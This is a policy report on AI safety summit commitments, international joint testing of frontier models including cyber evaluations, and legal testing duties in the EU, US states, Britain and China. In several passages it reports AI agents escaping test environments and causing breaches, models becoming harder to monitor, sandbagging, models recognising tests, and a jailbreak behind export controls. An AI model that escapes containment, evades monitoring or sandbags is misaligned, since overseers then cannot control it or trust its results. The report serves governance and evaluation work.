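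The promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks exceed the thresholds is more important, and much harder to check. To keep it, a company would have to conclude that its own safeguards were inadequate and then act at its own expense. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it cited the model's conduct rather than a capability threshold, so the decision isn't clear evidence of a company keeping this promise. Anthropic's weakened pledge to pause is hard to reconcile with the commitments it signed in Seoul, which make no exception for competition. But Anthropic sets its own thresholds and therefore decides when the Seoul promise applies, so outsiders can't easily show that the company has broken it.

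Governments have not produced the shared thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul. They agreed on none at the Paris or New Delhi summits. In September 2026, leaders were still calling for an institution to act when models cross thresholds, although nobody had defined those thresholds.

Governments and companies have mostly kept their promises to found, write or publish something. They have been worse at keeping promises that would have required a company to give up a release or a government to accept a limit set jointly with others. Given this record, the Paris Call's repository has a reasonable chance of being created, but each developer will probably still decide whether to allow independent evaluation.

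### Do the texts need force?

Critics usually say that voluntary promises don't work. The French safety group CeSIA says the Paris Call has no means of enforcement, according to Stanciuc, and the text contains no shared limits on risk. The French presidency's statement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he has no objection to the text. But he said it would never work without regulators to follow up, because it hadn't worked before.

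Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin civil-rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, rejects the September call's whole approach. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he argues that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He thinks the EU and the US could act now by enforcing existing European law and laws against hacking, with prison sentences for executives or fines in the billions.

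Spielkamp is right about speed, given how much models' cyber skills improved in the three years between Bletchley and the Paris Call. But hacking laws apply mostly after an attack, whereas tests before release are meant to prevent one. European law also applies only to developers who do business in Europe. Governments can enforce existing laws while they negotiate, so his argument supports acting now more than it supports giving up on an agreement.

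Without the institutes that governments founded around the first summits, there would be no Zero Energy results and far less public evidence that does not come from developers. Voluntary promises can also help lead to binding rules. Laws in California and the EU now refer to safety frameworks of the kind that companies promised in Seoul. It is therefore too sweeping to say that summits have not worked, but it is hard to say how much of this they caused. Britain was building a team to test frontier models before Bletchley, and the companies with the earliest frameworks wrote them without an international promise. The summits probably made more difference to countries and companies that would otherwise have started later or not at all.

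The greatest weakness of these agreements may be that they cannot bind governments that have not signed them, which enforcement clauses would not fix. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* questions how effective the Paris Call can be without the two countries that lead the AI race. Both countries belong to the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use the presidency to broker a global agreement. Agreement on specific tests will be difficult even among countries that favour cooperation. After the Paris meeting, Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported more exchange on risk assessment but stressed that states may take different approaches to overseeing models.

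## How do governments test models together?

Governments can agree on how to measure AI even when they disagree about how to oversee it. Some have run joint tests since 2024, but they have made more progress on shared methods than on shared results. The United States and China have so far only discussed exchanging testing methods.

### From safety to measurement

Governments promised in Seoul in May 2024 that their testing institutes would cooperate, and the institutes formed a network that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Before the network's first meeting, *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024) urged members to agree on some safety practices, particularly what companies' safety frameworks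 should contain.

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes narrowed its focus and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with the UK as coordinator. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names. According to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*, the change puts comparable, scientific testing ahead of safety frameworks. The British announcement, DSIT's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the work mainly as a way to build public trust so that more people and businesses adopt AI.

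The narrower aim probably makes it easier for governments with different policies to stay in the network, because they can agree on how to measure a capability without agreeing on what level of it is unacceptable. But it leaves no obvious forum for agreeing on the shared thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul.

### Three joint exercises

Members have published three joint testing exercises. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first, a pilot, in 2024. The second tested models in several languages, and the third, in 2025, tested agents. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied each institute's role and found no later exercise.

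The third exercise was the largest, and every member except the United States took part. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) identifies the models only by letter, because the institutes were more interested in improving their methods than in rating particular models.

Singapore led the half of the joint test that covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models acted as agents, using simulated tools to carry out 158 tasks in English and eight other languages. An agent passed a task if it behaved safely, for example by refusing to look for a fake passport. The better model passed no more than about 57% of tasks in any language, and the other no more than about 35%.

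These tasks tested safeguards, but the Canadian institute found that a model can appear well behaved because it lacks capability. One model leaked less sensitive information in Farsi than in English. The institute attributes this to the model's difficulty using tools that contained Farsi text, which often kept it from finishing the harmful task. The institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

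AISI led the cyber half, working with the EU AI Office and Australia. They tested two open models on Cybench, which has 40 difficult capture-the-flag tasks, and InterCode, which has 79 easier ones. The Cybench software came from CAISI, although the United States did not take part in the exercise. The institutes agreed on a standard set-up of ten attempts per task, up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and the same tools. Each then changed different settings. In one set of baseline runs, the stronger model succeeded in about 11% of attempts on Cybench and 68% on InterCode, compared with about 8% and 57% for the weaker one.

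### Why the same test can give different scores

The three institutes designed the exercise to find out what changes a score, not to measure how much their results would differ. Some differences are inevitable because of chance. If two institutes each make ten attempts at a task that a model solves half the time, their success rates will differ by 30 percentage points or more about a quarter of the time. Over a whole benchmark, much of this variation averages out. On Cybench, at success rates of around 10%, two institutes' scores should rarely differ by more than about 4 percentage points through chance alone. A larger gap would suggest that their tests differed in some way.

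Faults in the test environment can cause this. The instructions for one InterCode task gave the wrong file name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another task required a download that the test machine could not make, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such faults in 40% of the weaker model's failed attempts and 13% of the stronger model's.

These faults could change how the two models compare. Leaving out the affected attempts would raise the weaker model's InterCode score from about 57% to 68%, but the stronger model's only from 68% to 70%, shrinking the gap from 11 points to about 2. This rough calculation overcorrects, since some of those attempts would have failed anyway. But two institutes with the same records could reach quite different conclusions depending on which attempts they excluded.

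Other causes varied in importance:

- **Choice of benchmark.** This had the largest effect of all. Governments that compare scores from different benchmarks may mostly be comparing the benchmarks.
- **Temperature.** This setting controls how random a model's output is. Raising it hurt one model's performance but not the other's. Seah and colleagues' results say that the stronger model was affected, while their summary says it was the weaker one.
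- **Token limit.** Doubling the limit to 5 million added almost no successes. The stronger model reached the limit in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but spent the extra tokens unproductively.
- **Prompts and tools.** Changing the prompt, or removing one of the tools for running commands, had no significant effect. The agents often found a way to do the missing tool's work with the other one.
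- **Automated grading.** In Singapore's half, the models that served as judges disagreed with human graders on 15–41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The result on token limits is already out of date, because newer models make good use of larger token budgets. If governments fixed a limit by treaty, it might suit one generation of models but cause tests to underestimate the capabilities of the next.

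### Who runs the test

An institute can take part in a joint exercise without being able to check its results. Adan and colleagues found that in each exercise the leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing them. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and designed the scoring. Neither Kenya nor Canada is documented as having run a model in any of the three exercises.

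The record does not show whether they chose this role. Dividing the work by expertise makes sense, and few other institutes could have judged answers in Kiswahili. But a government that only translates and grades a test must trust whoever ran it. Adan and colleagues recommend that each participant get direct access to the models, lead part of the exercise, and be free to publish separately. These conditions would matter even more for cyber tests, because a government might use the results to plan its own defences.

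### The network's first guide

In July 2026, the network met in Seoul and completed its first guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is meant for outside evaluators who use existing tests that a program or another model can grade. It advises them to:

- decide in advance what the test should measure, and check that the best models have not already outgrown it or seen its answers in training;
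- score all models in the same way, while adapting prompts to each model if the aim is to find the most it can do;
- compare automated grades with human ones on a sample of answers;
- keep complete records, including the model version, the settings and the company that hosted the model, since hosting can change how well a model performs;
- read transcripts for signs of cheating or of recognising the test, bearing in mind that a model may recognise a test without writing so.

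The guide also tells evaluators to keep the tasks they use for improving prompts and settings separate from those they use for the final score. Otherwise they may find settings that happen to suit those tasks and overestimate the model's ability. As a rule of thumb, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. On Cybench, that split would leave only 8 to 12 tasks for the final score, too few to separate models of similar ability. Evaluators with a small benchmark would do better to tune on a different one.

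If evaluators followed this advice, it would be much easier to work out why two scores differ. But the guide does not cover agents, safeguards, uplift studies or how to interpret results, so it leaves out cyber ranges and most of the judgements that governments have to make. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that the network will turn to agents next. That work will also matter to the signatories of the Paris Call, who expect NAAIMES to help make results comparable.

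### Britain and the United States

Britain and the United States cooperate more closely than any other members of the network. In April 2024, before the network existed, they agreed to develop tests together. ITPro's *US and UK sign deal to steer global AI safety standards* reports that they planned at least one joint test of a publicly available model and were considering staff exchanges.

AISI and CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, is the clearest published result of their cooperation on dangerous capabilities. Moonshot released the model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. Because the weights would soon be public, AISI and CAISI tested the model within a week of its release, and CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July.

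They used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in exploiting each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. The second was AISI's 32-step range "The Last Ones", which the model attempted ten times with the usual limit of 100 million tokens. The table compares Kimi K3 with the leading American models and with GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model on cyber tests in June.

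| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | – |
| Exploits that let an attacker run any code | 0 of 41 | – | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in "The Last Ones" | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| "The Last Ones" completed | 1 of 10 | – | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind the American models. The exploit results show this best, since a model with no successes in 41 tries is unlikely to have a true success rate above about 9%. Kimi K3's single completed attack still matters because the model can evidently take over a small, weakly defended network from a starting position inside it. The 95% interval for its success rate, about 2% to 40%, is too wide to show how often it would succeed. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that this ability is no longer confined to a few closed models.

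Evaluators could run only some of the usual tests because of Moonshot's hosting arrangements, so Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based on ExploitBench alone and is less certain than those of other models. The known limits of "The Last Ones", such as its lack of defenders, also apply. Evaluators switched off the American models' safeguards, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison measures ability fairly, but it understates how useful Kimi K3 might be to an ordinary attacker, who would face refusals from the American models.

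The American government competes with China in AI, so it has an interest in showing that Chinese models trail. AISI's involvement makes the finding somewhat more credible, though Britain is a close American ally. The cooperation is unequal because most of the strongest models are American. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June to comply with the US export-control directive, government users in allied countries lost access without warning, as Woodward and Rogoyski note.

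### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China began to discuss practical cooperation in the autumn. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported the outcome of their September summit. That month, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, also discussed an emergency mechanism for telling each other's governments about serious AI incidents. It is meant to keep an accident or a misunderstanding from becoming a national security crisis. For example, if an American company's agents broke into a Chinese network during a test, Beijing might mistake it for a deliberate attack.

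The mechanism was not yet working by mid-November, and the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials, according to VOA (2026), citing Reuters. Bessent said the two sides would use talks in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other and to share ways of testing advanced systems.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result Bessent announced was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese government's account promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Sharing ways of testing models was therefore still only a plan. The two leaders were due to meet again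 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

Rivalry makes even this modest plan difficult. Days before the meeting, the United States further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and afterwards Bessent spoke of "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyber attacks. In July, Xi promised cooperation with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which observers see as a rival to American-led efforts, according to Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026).

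Chinese institutions have already published PACEbench and AGENTCYBERRANGE, and Carnegie Mellon University has published ExploitBench, which AISI and CAISI have used. China and the United States could each run the other's tests on their own models and compare how well the tests work, without signing a treaty or disclosing their scores.

### What a cyber test gives away

Scores and test records are harder to share than methods, because a good cyber test produces information that would help an attacker. A high score for an unreleased model reveals to other governments what a country's companies can do. The record of a successful run may contain a working exploit for software that the country's own hospitals and ministries use.

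| What a government shares | What a partner can do with it | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
| Methods, such as budgets and scoring rules | Run similar tests on its own models | Little, unless they include ways to make a model a better attacker |
| Scores | Judge how dangerous a model is | The abilities of unreleased models |
| The test itself | Repeat it and check the scores | Tasks that developers could train on, and possibly how a country protects its networks |
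| Transcripts and exploits | Find errors and see how the model succeeded | Working attacks and unpatched flaws |

After San Diego, the network's members listed the question of what evaluators should share as open, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The Canadian institute has since argued that evaluators should be open about a test's purpose and methods but practise "selective disclosure", holding back sensitive material such as cyber datasets.

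States do share some results. AISI publishes scores for American models, and the Kimi K3 assessment gave scores for both American and Chinese models. These models were public or close to release, so a determined rival could have learned most of what the scores revealed. A test also doesn't have to expose a country's real weaknesses. AISI's cyber ranges simulate fictional companies, although a successful attack on one may also work against real networks with the same software and settings.

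The two countries' release practices also complicate cooperation. Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, so American and British evaluators can test them as thoroughly as they like. Chinese evaluators can study Astra or Mythos only as customers, if they have access at all, and then face the models' refusals. If both governments shared complete results, China would probably learn more than the United States would, which gives the US government a reason to share methods but not results.

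### Could an international body work?

The leaders who called in September for an international institution wanted it to convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold. Such an institution could do this without seeing any transcripts. Members would agree on a range, a budget and a number of attempts, and each would report only whether one of its models had completed the range in, say, at least five of ten attempts.

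This would reveal little about a model, but a government could easily produce a false report by choosing a weak scaffold or repeating the ten attempts until the model did badly. Chance could also distort the result, since a model with a true success rate of 30% would succeed at least five times in ten about 15% of the time. More attempts would solve the problem of chance, but not dishonesty. To prevent dishonesty, inspectors would have to watch the test inside the developer's premises, where they would face the same problem of mutual secrecy as embedded evaluators. The United States and China seem unlikely to accept this soon. Interfax-Ukraine's *Трамп на саміті АТЕС виступив проти глобального регулювання ШІ* ("Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the APEC summit") reports that, at the Shenzhen summit, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation that could control or restrain the technology.

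A more realistic body would test only models that the public can already use or download, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. It would need no government's permission, and publishing its scores would reveal few national secrets. It could report any unknown flaws it found to the software's maintainers. If it included Chinese evaluators and let each member rerun the tests, its findings would be harder to dismiss as propaganda. Washington might accept a body that only measured, since Trump objected to control and the United States still belongs to NAAIMES.

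Such a body could report how much help an ordinary attacker can get from AI and how quickly that is changing. It would miss the most capable models, which developers use internally before releasing them. The models in the Hugging Face breach were at that stage, and the American and Chinese warning mechanism is supposed to cover serious incidents of that kind. Two governments can warn each other about such an incident without exchanging test scores, so the mechanism may be easier to build than a shared testing regime.

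## Where has testing become a legal duty?

The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous capabilities, and its regulator can test the models too. Legal duties elsewhere are narrower or absent. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish how they assess severe risks, and Illinois will require outside audits from 2028. Britain relies on voluntary agreements. China requires tests, but mostly of the content a model produces.

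### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose AI on providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning very capable models that could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

Article 55 of the Act requires the developers of these models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial tests. Developers must also assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use, report serious incidents, and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since August 2025. Evaluating models this way requires standard protocols, but few exist yet for cyber agents. The first NAAIMES guide, for example, does not cover agents.

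The Act does not list specific tests. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted in 2025, fills much of the gap. Signing is voluntary, but it gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The Code's chapter on safety and security asks signatories to:

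1. **Identify the risks.** Every signatory must consider cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes making large, sophisticated attacks possible for less skilled people and making skilled attackers more effective.
2. **Evaluate the model.** Testers should elicit its abilities as well as a realistic attacker could, and guard against sandbagging.
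3. **Bring in outside evaluators.** A signatory can skip this step if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none.
4. **Compare the results with limits set in advance.** If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory should not go ahead until it has reduced the risk.
5. **Report to the AI Office,** the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

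Most of these steps resemble developers' own safety frameworks and share their main weakness, which is that developers set their own limits. The difference is that a regulator sees the developers' reasoning and can challenge it.

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, has described testing by outside experts as an obligation under the Act (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). That is stronger than the law's wording, since Article 55 does not mention outside experts and the Code's requirement to use them has exceptions. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that its own tests are enough.

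The Code also requires signatories to assign responsibility for risk within the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works. Signatories must give the people who hold these responsibilities enough money, staff, information and computing power. This addresses a weakness in the frameworks that SaferAI graded in 2025, most of which named no executive in charge of risk.

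People who build a powerful scaffold around another company's model may escape these duties. Riegler and colleagues point out that such builders do not fit clearly into any of the roles the Act defines, such as provider or deployer. Yet the scaffold may determine whether the model can carry out an attack.

### What the Commission can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and information, and can evaluate a model itself if the answers are insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The office can then require changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Companies that break the rules, ignore a request or obstruct an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

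The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) sets out how an evaluation would work. The Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it, including more access than the developer's own employees have. METR's access at Anthropic, by comparison, excludes details of the models' architecture. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do, which would help keep test questions secret.

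The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests. When judging their independence, it must consider whether they had a contract with any developer in at least the previous twelve months. This is a sensible safeguard, but the most experienced experts often work for organisations with such contracts, including Apollo Research and Irregular. The rule does not automatically exclude them, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence.

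If there is an urgent risk of serious harm, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only after a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act. A high score on a cyber test would not be enough alone, because the developer might have tested the model properly and protected it well.

### The first requests

The AI Office used its new powers within a month to request information from companies. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which another account says is the day Virkkunen confirmed them. In one set of requests, the Office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other set, about training data and copyright, went to more than 30 companies.

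The Commission then turned to the summer's incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office considered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews). On 9 October, the Commission convened its panel of scientific experts to discuss loss of control and the difficulty of monitoring new models.

On 6 November, the Commission sent both companies more questions. According to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*, it asked how many incidents there had been, which had occurred in Europe, which models had caused them, and how the companies had changed their practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, writes that it also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen said that the companies had reported incidents,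 but that the Commission had learned of some from the press. She added that companies sometimes seem not to know what their own agents are doing. A legal duty to report cannot solve that problem unless developers also monitor their agents well.

KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies to the European Commission arrived on 24 November. In December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The Commission has therefore not yet shown how it would use its power to test a model.

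### Does the law cover a model under test?

Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. Zhang Ying explains in a September 2026 commentary for *Internet Law Review* that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This exclusion may apply to the internal research model that OpenAI mainly blames for the Hugging Face breach.

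A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. If the Act applies only once a model has escaped, the Commission could punish the escape but could hardly require precautions to prevent it.

Bloomberg's sources also suggested that the incidents reveal a failure to assess risk during internal research. This argument fits Article 55 better, because Article 55 mentions risks from a model's development. But a developer could reply that it covers a model's development only if the model has reached the market. The Commission would have an easier case if the model was already on sale when the incident happened.

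Even if the Commission wins this argument, it needs people who can run the tests. The journalist Ana Pisonero Hernández reported before August that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain found the planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged EU leaders to build the capacity to check developers' evaluation results, because the strictest duties currently depend on what developers declare about themselves.

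### American states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for assessing catastrophic risk and follow it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and describe the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties per violation.

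Developers must assess dangerous capabilities, but they choose the tests and thresholds. They can satisfy the rule on outside evaluators by stating that they used none.

SB 53 also defines cyber risk more narrowly than the EU Code does. Its definition of catastrophic risk covers cyber attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but not a model's help for a human attacker. For biological and chemical weapons, the definition does cover expert-level help. A model that helped criminals attack many more targets could therefore fall outside the cyber part of the definition if the criminals directed the attacks themselves, although AI seems to have increased cyber risk mostly in this way so far.

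New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and largely follows California's approach. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law relies on disclosure instead.

Illinois goes further by requiring annual third-party audits from 2028. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a similar requirement, in 2024. However, an auditor may check whether a company followed its own procedures without testing the model, so the value of the Illinois law will depend on what auditors have to examine.

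Zhang notes that the states have begun to extend their laws to the period before release. California counts the computing power used to retrain a model, and Illinois lists development among the activities it regulates. But the main disclosure duties still begin when a company deploys a model, which leaves a gap before deployment, as in Europe.

### The federal position and the White House Accord

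No federal statute requires developers to test for dangerous capabilities. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 came closest by requiring developers of the largest models to give the government their red-team test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, and that December he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. CAISI still depends on voluntary agreements.

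On 29 September 2026, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that day that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board.

Both the accord and the Illinois law involve external auditors, but a company that dismisses its auditor under the accord breaks no law. The accord's advantages are that it includes Google and Meta, neither of which signed the Paris Call in November, and that it did not have to wait until 2028. If companies keep to it, they could develop auditing methods that later laws make compulsory.

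### Two models under export controls

The US government's most forceful action against a model relied on none of these arrangements. In June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before providing Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including foreign nationals inside the United States, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from domestic ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. Reports that the models were "suspended" are right about the effect, but the government had not ordered Anthropic to switch them off for Americans.

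The claim that a jailbreak prompted the directive is based on Anthropic's account of the government's reasons. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the underlying ability, reporting that Anthropic's most advanced model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Both explanations can be true, since a jailbreak matters more when the model is dangerous.

The role of testing in ending the restriction is clearer. Riegler and colleagues report that CAISI's researchers judged the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The government restored access after about three weeks, with conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity.

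Test results can therefore have legal consequences even where no law requires a test. Anthropic has since proposed a scale from 0 to 4 to make jailbreaks easier to compare. It rates how much capability a jailbreak adds, how broadly it works, how easily an attacker could use it and how easy it is to discover. A jailbreak scores 0 if a public tool would give the same result with similar time and effort. With such a scale, the two sides could at least have used the same measure in their June dispute.

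### Britain and China

British law does not require developers to test frontier models or to give AISI access to them. The government's September 2026 update on AI listed no bill that would change this. That month, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator.

AISI has published much more about models' cyber abilities than the Commission has, despite the Commission's stronger powers. Developers may cooperate more readily with an institute that cannot fine them, and AISI has had three years to build its tests. But AISI cannot require developers to give it enough time to test a model, or stop a release after a bad result.

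China has binding rules, but the best-known ones address risks other than dangerous capabilities. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a security assessment for public services that could influence opinion or mobilise people. A 2025 national standard lists 31 kinds of risk to check, such as banned political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy. Developers test a model's answers to banks of questions, which is closer to a safeguard test than to a cyber range. Passing would show little about whether a model like Kimi K3 can take over a network. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework* discusses cyber attacks, weapons and loss of control, but only as guidance.

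### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who must test | For what | Who checks | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Systemic risks, including cyber offence | The AI Office, which can run its own tests | The developer must reduce the risk; the Commission can restrict the model and fine breaches |
| California, New York (from 2027) and Illinois | Large frontier developers, mostly by methods they choose | Catastrophic risks | State officials, mainly through reports; in Illinois, also auditors from 2028 | Mostly whatever the developer's own framework prescribes |
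| White House Accord | Nobody by law; six companies accept controls | Matters covered by their internal controls | An external auditor and a board committee | Nothing that a court can enforce |
| US export controls, June 2026 | Nobody; CAISI tested the safeguards | Resistance to misuse | The federal government | A licence requirement, lifted after the test |
| United Kingdom | Nobody by law; developers agree to tests | Cyber, biological and other dangerous capabilities | AISI | AISI can warn the developer and the public |
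| China | Providers of certain public AI services | Mainly harmful or banned content | The internet regulator | It can refuse to register the service |

### From summit promises to law

The AI Act borrows some of its language from the first AI summit. One of its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, says that international approaches have identified risks from "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The same phrase appears in the summit's Bletchley Declaration, which governments adopted about five weeks before EU negotiators reached a deal on the Act. The EU was already working on rules for general-purpose models before the summit, so the summit probably influenced how the Act describes the danger more than the decision to regulate it.

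The Code is probably linked to the Seoul commitments, but less directly. The Act requires the AI Office to take international approaches into account when helping to draw up codes. Under the Code, as under the Seoul commitments, developers have to write a safety framework, set limits in advance and hold back a model that exceeds them. But Anthropic and OpenAI had such frameworks before Seoul, so the Code's drafters could have taken the idea from those companies.

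California's legislature stated in SB 53 that major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily, and that not all of them reported enough. The law therefore has a documented link to industry practice, which the Seoul summit helped to spread, but not to the summit itself. New York's law has a less direct connection to the summit, since it follows California's.

At the Seoul summit, companies promised only to consider independent evaluations "as appropriate". The EU Code and Illinois's audit rules are stricter. The laws have gone no further than the summits on thresholds, since both the EU Code and California's law leave each developer to define the level of capability it considers too dangerous.
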